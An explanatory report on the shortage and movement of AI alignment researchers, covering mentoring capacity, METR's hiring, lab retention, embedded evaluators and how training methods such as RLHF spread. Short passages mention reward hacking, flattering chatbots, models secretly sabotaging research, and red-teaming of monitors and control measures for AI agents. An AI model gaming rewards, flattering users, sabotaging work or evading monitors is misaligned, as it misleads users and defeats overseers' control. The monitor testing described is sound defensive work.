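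The shortage includes managers as well as scientists. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on 31 interviews from 2024, divided staff into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* explains that Connectors define new research agendas, Iterators develop them through experiments, and Amplifiers help teams grow. In 2024, frontier companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, while organisations growing from 10 to 30 people also prioritised Amplifiers. Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

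Amplifiers such as research managers can partly relieve the shortage of mentors. At MATS, research managers guide and coordinate fellows' work, which leaves mentors more time for the scientific judgements only they can make. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so organisations can recruit them from a wider group.

### A worked example of the mentor shortage

The following example shows why more applicants need not mean more experienced researchers. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

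Suppose there are 300 mentors, and each can supervise two junior employees at a time, each of whom needs two years of supervision. The field then has 600 supervised jobs, and 300 of them open each year. Suppose also that each year 1,000 people finish fellowships and want one of these jobs, and that half of those who get one become mentors five years after starting.

| Change | People seeking a job | Jobs opening each year | People without one | New mentors a year, after five years |
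|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 150 |
| Twice as many fellows | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 150 |
| 60 more mentors | 1,000 | 360 | 640 | 180 |
| Supervision takes 18 months | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 200 |

Doubling the number of fellows would leave 1,000 more people disappointed without producing any more researchers. Cutting supervision from 24 months to 18 would have the same effect on jobs as adding 100 mentors. If 30 mentors moved to jobs where they supervised nobody, 30 fewer places would open each year, and five years later there would be 15 fewer new mentors a year.

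The example leaves out one benefit of fellowships. Employers choosing from 2,000 applicants should find better ones than they would from 1,000, and better juniors may become independent sooner. If these juniors needed 18 months of supervision, the extra fellows would indirectly have created the 100 additional jobs in the last row. This depends on employers recognising the better applicants, which Teichman's interviews suggest they find difficult.

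Mentoring fellows is less of a burden than supervising employees, but the same people do both. A MATS cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and the mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other employers. A company that stopped its staff from mentoring would reduce the number of researchers trained for other organizations.

### Whether the shortage is real

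Rising pay, posts that stay open, and organisations that have money but do not grow are better evidence of a shortage than employers' complaints, because employers nearly always say that good people are hard to find. METR, the non-profit evaluator, shows most of these signs.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but was limited by a lack of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the interview in detail. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the shortage restricted which questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would like the whole field to be ten times larger.

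Pay has risen. In 2024, METR advertised a salary of $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists. In March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertisement offered $285,548 to $503,116, an increase of 81% at the bottom of the range and 38% at the top. In another version of *Member of Technical Staff*, METR gave a lower range but said that very experienced and exceptional researchers might get much more than the stated maximum.

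METR has also grown slowly. McAleese put its staff at 31 full-time equivalents in 2025, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person non-profit in April 2026, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* repeats Business Insider's figure of around 35. In the six months to August 2026, METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay 140 people its top advertised salary for a year, though the money has to cover more than salaries and may be spread over several years. Much of it arrived too recently to have affected these staff numbers, so METR's size in 2027 will be a better test of whether more funding lets it grow faster.

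METR's staff are in demand. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff, about a sixth of the organization, access much like that of its own employees. If OpenAI, Google and Meta made the same arrangement, each with different people, the four companies would need 24 of METR's roughly 35 staff.

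The evidence on open posts is weaker. A job board still listed the March advertisement on 12 June, but an employer that hires continuously may leave an advertisement up while filling several jobs from it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions "strong interest from candidates". METR evidently has applicants, so Barnes's complaint must be that too few of them can do the work.

High pay at METR also does not prove that alignment expertise in particular is scarce. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, which pay high salaries to machine learning engineers of every kind. It would have to offer a lot even if alignment specialists were plentiful, as long as they could also get jobs improving a company's products. And METR mainly evaluates models, so its hiring difficulties are only indirect evidence about the supply of people who know how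 to align them.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR offers no shares. He also said that common standards or regulation could let the field grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the researchers that outside evaluators need already work for AI companies. The shortage outside those companies would then come partly from the shares they offer staff and from doubts about how much influence an outside evaluator has, and training more beginners would do little about either.

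### How far employers create the shortage

Career advisers have reasons to overstate demand. Rodriguez, of 80,000 Hours, told listeners in late 2026 that many AI safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they "can't find the right people", and urged her audience to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She also warned them to expect rejections and said employers want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. The shortage and the likelihood of rejection can both be real, but a listener who remembers only the shortage will overestimate their chances. She disclosed that 80,000 Hours shares a major funder, Coefficient Giving, with some of the organisations she recommends.

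*A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, by contrast, describes technical alignment research and governance as increasingly competitive and suggests that the bottlenecks are probably elsewhere. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* similarly argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though research is not the most neglected career in the field. Both claims are compatible with Teichman's findings, because we should expect competition for junior research posts if there are too few people to supervise junior researchers.

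*New talent is coming to AI safety* poses a stronger challenge, drawing on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Employers reported receiving hundreds of applications for a single post, 670 in one case, yet posts stayed open for months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

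Leaving a post empty also has a downside, which should seem especially serious to people who think dangerous AI may be only a few years away. *New talent is coming to AI safety* argues that employers underestimate this downside. The spring 2026 review lends some support to this view, as it found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. If they choose to leave those places empty, their acceptance rates partly reflect how strict their standards are.

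However, this evidence is mostly about other kinds of work. The 18 professionals came from fields such as policy, law, consulting and operations, and the post with 670 applicants was for "special projects". AI safety organisations may well be wrong to reject someone with 20 years' experience in government who would make a good operations manager, but that would be weak evidence that they also reject good alignment researchers. Employers also have some reason to be cautious. One found that applicants with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

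Employers also have more reason to be cautious when supervisors are scarce. A bad hire uses a senior researcher's time as well as a salary, and in the example above would take up half of that mentor's capacity until they left. But the same reasoning favours quick trials and quick dismissals over an eight-month search. Experienced alignment researchers probably are scarce, and employers probably make matters worse by being slow to try people they don't know. There is no good estimate of how much each contributes.

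### Whether outside engineers could help

Alignment organisations that can't train people fast enough might hire engineers trained elsewhere. *How much technical talent is there?*, which Coefficient Giving funded, looked for such engineers in consulting firms. The study screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning services, with nearly 3.3 million employees between them. It used keyword filters and language models to assess LinkedIn profiles, after testing both on 585 CVs that two people had rated by hand. It estimated that the firms had 1,121 people with strong technical research skills in machine learning, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 252 and 3,165.

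Even that wide range depends heavily on assumptions. In testing, the chosen method correctly rejected 92.6% of the unsuitable CVs. Across 3.3 million people, a 7.4% error rate would wrongly select more than 240,000, over 200 times the final estimate, so the researchers had to build in assumptions about how common such people are at consulting firms. When they applied the method to Anthropic, it found nine machine learning researchers among 2,000 employees. They called this implausible and attributed it to assumptions meant for consultancies and a lack of individual CV assessments for that company.

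The practical test is more convincing, though small. The researchers approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight took part in a three-day trial. Each had to take an existing method for making a model "unlearn" selected knowledge, extend it to work in several stages, and add it to a set of evaluation programs. Three companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

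These companies wanted the work and got through an application process, so a typical consultancy would probably do worse. More than half of the 97 were not among the 403 firms in the main estimate, so we can't apply the success rate to the 1,121 people. The task also tested engineering more than alignment. Developers use unlearning largely to remove dangerous knowledge that a user might exploit, and the companies received a defined problem instead of having to find one.

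Even the highly competent consulting firms preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, specify the results and take responsibility for the research direction. Consultants could therefore replace some junior staff while adding to the demand for senior ones. They might still make better use of a senior researcher's time than new graduates would, since a firm can manage its own engineers and catch ordinary coding mistakes, but the study did not measure how much direction the firms needed. A lagging developer could probably buy this engineering help without much trouble, but it would need at least one experienced alignment researcher to decide what the engineers should build and judge whether it had worked.

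## How researchers move between companies, universities and governments

A developer that lacks experienced alignment researchers can hire them faster than it can train them. But researchers who change jobs mostly seem to join another leading company, an outside evaluator or a government institute, or start their own organisation. No dataset tracks alignment researchers separately, so the evidence is limited to individual cases and a few figures for AI staff in general. Very little of it shows researchers moving to developers that lack experienced alignment staff.

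### Between the leading companies

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, they cited concerns about governance when they left. Several had worked on GPT-3 and on training models from human preferences, so Anthropic started with experience in both.

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling systems much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. According to The Decoder, Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for putting new products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

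Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team before joining Leike's team at Anthropic in January 2026. She spent her last year at OpenAI working on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Anthropic could have read whatever OpenAI published on this, but Vallone presumably also knows which approaches OpenAI tried and dropped.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work twice more in 2026. In February it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had mainly promoted the company's mission, so the change affected little technical expertise. In July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice-president for both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left that month. His work had covered model alignment, reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research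 as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Working more closely with researchers may give safety staff earlier influence over training, but they may find it harder to object to a release if their manager is also responsible for research progress.

Not everyone moves towards Anthropic. OpenAI filled a senior safety job with an Anthropic employee in 2026, as mentioned earlier.

### How often people leave

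The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that uses its hiring database to help the companies it invests in. Its 2025 report found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that these are the shares of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, so they predate the very large pay offers that Meta and others made from mid-2025.

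Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire also found OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and Google DeepMind engineers almost 11 times more likely. It is unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for the companies' sizes. If it compared only the number of people moving each way, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an individual OpenAI engineer would be less than three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer would be to move to OpenAI. The investor's next report, SignalFire (2026), does not update the retention or transfer figures for individual AI companies.

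Zeki Data, a British data company, has published newer figures from its analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The analysis, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), used public information from August 2026.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (hired 2021 to early 2023) | Research and engineering hires per departure |
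|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The last column exaggerates how much better Anthropic is at keeping people, because a fast-growing company makes many hires for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, departures that year would equal about 7% of Anthropic's starting staff and 21% of OpenAI's. That threefold gap is still large, but smaller than the fourfold gap in the last column.

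Google DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in Anthropic and OpenAI that might rise in value when those companies go public.

All these figures cover AI researchers or engineers in general. Alignment researchers may behave differently, since some choose an employer for its attitude to safety and would turn down better pay elsewhere. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, an unofficial count, found only 27 publicly reported moves among six leading companies between January 2025 and August 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI to Meta. It does not record which of the 27 people worked on alignment.

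### From universities to companies

Universities have trouble keeping alignment researchers partly because they lack full access to the most capable models. A professor can study an open-weight model in detail and query a stronger one through a company's paid service, but she cannot retrain the stronger model or look inside it. Geoffrey Irving, who has led alignment teams at two companies, accepts in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that some research is easiest inside an AI company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale and work that needs complete access to the internals of the most capable models.

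Companies also pay much more. Even METR's top salary, which has to compete with theirs, is several times what most professors earn.

Stanford University's AI Index reported that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada going into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from about 42% to 20%. These figures are several years old and cover only new graduates, across all of AI. Comparable figures for established professors or for alignment do not seem to exist.

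Samuel Bowman, a professor, led a research group at New York University, where he helped create widely used tests of how well models understand language. He went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. When a professor like him moves to a company, the university loses a supervisor as well as a researcher. The company gains someone who is skilled at designing experiments and supervising beginners but may have no experience preparing a commercial model for release.

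However, companies can make themselves less attractive to academics by restricting publication, since universities can still offer the freedom to publish. Google DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI research, according to a 2025 Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Zeki thinks this may have weakened one of the main attractions for research-minded staff. One former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

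### Into government and non-profits

Beth Barnes gained experience at two AI companies before founding METR, a non-profit. According to her METR biography, she worked on forecasting AI progress with DeepMind's chief scientist and then on alignment at OpenAI, where she helped set safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. METR now examines models from several developers, so her expertise helps more than one company.

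Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) in April 2024. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the move partly because he thought coordination was important and had too few resources.

In his first few days at the institute, colleagues asked him to check the technical details in the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges by AI companies. At first, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent only about 20% on a specialism, which by then was alignment, and the rest on advising teams across the institute. A government seems to need such a person more to answer technical questions as they come up than to work on any single project.

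The institute also did its own research on AI control. No developer had such monitoring or restrictions when the work began, so staff built simulated defences and tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed such monitors. Irving does not claim that the institute caused this, but people outside the companies had at least been working on the problem before the companies had any such defences to inspect.

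He left in 2026, mainly because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation he co-founded. The British institute kept him as an adviser but had to look for a replacement. A government with a few senior alignment researchers can lose one for personal reasons, however good its pay and policies are.

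People also go from non-profits to companies, as Karnofsky did when he joined Anthropic.

### The resignations and new companies of 2026

Reporters have described many of the people who left AI companies in 2026 as safety researchers, or treated their departures as evidence about safety, but fewer of them worked on alignment.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that his team examined misuse and misalignment, including chatbots that flatter their users. He said he had faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Scripps News reports that Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same month, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

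Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies him as a pretraining researcher, which means he worked on the earlier stage in which a model learns from bulk text. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

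| Person | Left | Work there | Alignment? | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | How models should treat vulnerable users | Yes | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Safeguards research | Partly | Poetry degree |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Research; objected to advertising | Apparently not | Not reported |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Partly | Not reported |
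| Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute | Chief scientist | Yes | Resolution |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining | No | Left the industry |
| Jeff Dean | Google DeepMind | Chief scientist | No | Discovery Loop, a start-up |

Anthropic therefore lost little alignment expertise when Coxon left, whatever effect the departure had on the public debate. It lost more when Sharma left, and no other developer gained that expertise.

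Researchers also move to start-ups. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research companies, founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Of the founders Singh names, only Sutskever had recently led an alignment team at a leading developer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion and aims to build a safe superintelligence as its only product. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. David Silver, whose start-up Nolan describes, is best known for game-playing systems such as AlphaGo.

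A new company with a safety aim may add to the alignment work, but it also competes for the same researchers. It could fall behind on alignment itself if it builds a capable model before it has a competent alignment team.

### What slows or redirects a move

Employees usually gain ownership of their company shares over several years, so a researcher who leaves early gives up some of them. The incentive to stay is strongest when the company seems likely to go public soon. A wealthy company that is behind in AI can compensate a new employee for the lost shares, but a non-profit or a government usually cannot. Shares also create a conflict of interest for safety staff, who may lose money if they recommend delaying a model.

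Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to threaten the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Confidentiality rules can also restrict current employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says some former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, the dismissals could reduce the exchange of knowledge even if all three employees broke the policies.

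California law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which prevent employees from joining a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign from one company and start at another the next week, though she must not take documents or disclose trade secrets. British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonable. In 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them.

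If a year passed before a new employer could use a researcher's knowledge, much of what she knew about current models would be out of date, but her judgement about which experiments are worth running would stay useful for longer.

A researcher on an American H-1B visa can change jobs only if the new employer files a petition. After losing a job, the researcher normally has only 60 days to find a new employer. Large companies have immigration lawyers on call, but a five-person non-profit, like many on McAleese's list, might never have sponsored anyone.

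In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000, which is high for a British civil servant but well under half of METR's top salary. The institute has still recruited senior people such as Irving. It probably has more trouble recruiting researchers who would like to work in government but need a company salary to pay their mortgage.

None of these obstacles applies only to laggards. If anything, California's law helps laggards, because a leading company there cannot use a non-compete clause to stop its staff from joining a careless competitor.

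### Whether anyone goes to a laggard

Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind, 21% went to Meta, which is the closest thing to a measurement of these moves. McAleese found only five full-time equivalent technical safety staff at Meta, so an extra alignment researcher could plausibly make a difference there. But most of those who moved were presumably hired to make Meta's models more capable.

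Even if alignment researchers moved between employers in the same proportions as everyone else, very few would arrive at any one company. If Google DeepMind had 40 of them, 10% left each year, and 21% of those who left went to Meta, Meta would gain one about every 14 months, and companies that attract fewer leavers would gain one less often.

There is no usable figure for the movement of researchers into xAI. Eastern Eye reported that half of the company's 12 founders had left by February 2026, but none of the reasons it reported concerned alignment. Dan Hendrycks began advising xAI in 2023 while remaining director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

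Zeki finds that Google DeepMind is losing some of its share of hiring in Europe and Asia to companies including Mistral and ByteDance. This finding covers researchers of all kinds, not just those working on alignment. If many capability researchers joined a company without alignment staff, the problem would get worse, because the company's models would improve without it getting better at controlling them.

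Lagging developers may try to hire alignment researchers and fail, or they may not try. Data on rejected offers and long vacancies would help to show which is happening, but companies rarely disclose rejected offers, and none of the figures above includes vacancies.

### Where a researcher does most good

Alignment researchers disagree about where they should work, and the disagreement affects how concentrated expertise becomes.

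People who favor working at the leading company usually argue that a researcher there can study the most capable models before anyone else, work with experienced colleagues, and have her methods used in a real product. If her team publishes what it learns, other developers benefit too. Some also hope that a careful company at the frontier will set standards for the industry and that people will believe its warnings about danger.

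One more researcher adds less to a company that already has many. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so one more would have increased that number by less than 1%. Concentration is also risky because colleagues who talk mainly to each other may all overlook the same problem. Researchers at an AI company may find it harder to criticise that company in public, and their presence may persuade outsiders that it is safer than it is.

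Responding to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both camps could cite this as evidence, since the lack of a plan at the leading company may mean either that it needs more good researchers or that more of them should be trying something else.

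Irving now prefers the second conclusion. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about would be better done inside an AI company, and that he was giving up research to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take". He accepts that companies have an advantage in work that needs the largest training runs or full access to the newest models, but he objects that their staff come to treat this work as the important part of the field. That belief, along with shared tastes and some groupthink, keeps company safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies. Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, and independent organisations can try others.

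His argument would be stronger with examples of important methods that company teams overlooked and outsiders developed. He also had an incentive to believe it, since he was about to start an independent organisation and needed people to join. But he had worked on both sides, and he held the opposite view when he was at a company. He does not promise that independence will succeed, as he expects to pursue several approaches, none of which is very likely to work alone.

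The argument for joining a company that lags in alignment is that an additional specialist can make more difference there. A company with no alignment specialists may be making mistakes that any experienced person would catch, such as rewarding a model for answers that merely sound right. The first specialist could correct these within months, whereas the 120th at Anthropic might spend the same time on a small improvement to an existing method.

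The first alignment specialist at a company can correct mistakes only if managers give her computing time, engineers and some say over releases. A company that doesn't care about alignment may give her none of these and still use her name in its publicity. She would also have nobody senior to learn from or to support her in an argument. I expect the move to be worthwhile mainly when the company's leaders have asked for help and put her authority in writing. A researcher can check this before signing a contract by asking who can delay a release and whether anyone ever has.

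Researchers who work outside the developers do not have to choose one company. At an evaluator or an independent laboratory, they can help many developers, including laggards, and can criticise all of them. But they have less access, so they may find a flaw without being able to see how the training produced it. They also cannot make anyone fix it.

### Lending experts instead of moving them

A secondment lets a researcher work inside a company for a limited time while another organisation employs her. METR has tried this on a small scale. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new weaknesses. Three weeks was evidently long enough to be useful, although this was partly security work.

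In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access much like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such placements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators test those claims and report publicly on them. This would make it harder for a company to choose a harmless topic and advertise the result.

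Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it clearly fails the letter's stricter test.

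METR fits both standards better, and Anthropic says METR will publish its risk assessments, but only six METR staff have access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He compares them with the much larger teams of examiners that work inside big banks. Suzu Labs sells security services, but the small number of METR staff supports his argument.

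OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which amounts to two years of one person's work.

These placements let two companies draw on some of the same experts. METR now has people learning about both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could recognise a mistake at one that it had already seen at the other, though confidentiality agreements will limit how much it can tell either company. An embedded evaluator's job is to find out whether a model is safe, so the company's own staff still have to make it safe.

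An embedded team could at least identify what staff are doing wrong at a developer that lags in alignment, without anyone having to give up shares or move. The developer would have to let the team in, and so far the detailed agreements are with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already employ many of the field's specialists.

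## What alignment researchers know that published methods leave out

A developer without alignment specialists can copy a lot of alignment work from published sources. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, the main training methods have been public for years, and several groups release complete training data and code. Much less is in print about adapting these materials to a new model or finding out why a model misbehaves after training. Researchers mostly learn these skills through practice or from colleagues. Sociologists call such unwritten know-how tacit knowledge, and their studies of physicists suggest that lacking it can delay a competent team by years.

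### Three published training methods

Leike's essay on alignment taxes sets out the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The central part of RLHF is a reward model that scores answers. If it scores answers A and B at r_A and r_B, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

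When developers train the main model on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting far from its starting point. Without some restraint, the model may learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly, such as long and flattering ones. Gaining reward in a way the developer did not intend is called reward hacking. A shorter variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

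Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, needs much less human labelling. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains how it works. The developer starts with a model that answers every request, however harmful, and a written list of principles (the constitution). The model answers prompts, criticises its answers against the principles and rewrites them. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers, then uses reinforcement learning, with a model instead of people judging the answers.

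OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about the relevant safety policy before it answers. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a version that outsiders built. They sorted requests into eight categories and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A request for help with an email to steal banking details, for example, came under privacy and personal data. They then gave a reasoning model about 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy, collected its reasoning and answers, and reduced these to about 1,000 training examples. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method that needs no retraining. The model first works on being helpful, then applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning and checks the result against the whole specification before answering.

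### How RLHF spread

RLHF has been public for longest, so it gives the best record of how quickly an alignment method reaches other developers.

| Date | Event | Months after InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind train game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's comparisons of short clips | |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT | 0 |
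| July 2023 | Meta releases its Llama 2 chat models for download | 18 |
| November 2024 | The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes Tülu 3, a detailed open recipe | 34 |
| September 2026 | Amazon researchers publish Rufus-Air, a recipe that uses public data and an open reward model | 56 |

A large company could evidently use the published method to build its own model within 18 months, and probably faster. Few companies had a commercial reason to hurry until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months later. The dates don't show how much Meta's staff learned from papers and how much from people who had done similar work elsewhere.

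RLHF also had two advantages that harder alignment methods may lack. First, it makes a model more useful, so companies want it. Gleave (2025), head of the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out in the talk *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that no law requires RLHF but a developer would be at a disadvantage without it. Second, customers can see, at least roughly, whether it has worked. A method for stopping a model from secretly sabotaging research might not appeal to customers, and could seem to have worked when it had failed. The 18 months are therefore a poor guide to how fast such a method would spread.

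### Aligning one model, step by step

A company that has trained a model on bulk text and wants to sell it as an assistant must first decide how the assistant should behave, and it can copy almost everything it needs for this. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), in May 2024. It revised the document the following February, drawing on what it had learned from using it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party catalogue entry, covers the October 2025 version, which OpenAI dedicated to the public domain. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude on the same terms in January 2026, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), so a competitor may use either document word for word.

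A developer that used a published constitution would still need to find out how the wording affects its own model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote short constitutions of about ten statements each and reworded them after testing early models. Two had similar aims, the flourishing of humanity and love for all living beings, but they produced models that differed in ways that would be hard to predict from reading them. The first model was more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, while the second was gentler and more contemplative.

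The next step is to turn the document into training data. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, example answers and rankings of possible answers, which help train later versions. But Maiya and colleagues note that Anthropic had not disclosed the full details of its character training. The company in our example would have to work out its own prompts and how much of each kind of data to use, or use public data.

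*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a developer can do with public data. The Amazon team trained an open-weight base model on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, coding, tool use and, finally, general conversation. They commissioned no new human labelling. Choosing the prompts for the last stage took some trial and error. When they used an unfiltered set that Anthropic had released in 2022, the model got worse at coding and following instructions. When they tried a more varied set, the reward model could not score its prompts reliably, and the model's scientific reasoning deteriorated. They went back to Anthropic's prompts and removed the faulty examples. A company that had made these mistakes before could have skipped both experiments, as can anyone who now reads the paper.

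Reward design depends on similar details. In one stage of the Amazon recipe, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A common formula divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. If 15 answers score the same and one scores higher, the higher one gets a weight of 3.75, whether it solved the problem or earned only a tenth of a point more in partial credit. A small grading error can then count as much as a real success. Someone had to suspect the division was a problem before they could test it. When Chang and colleagues removed it, the model did better at every matched evaluation.

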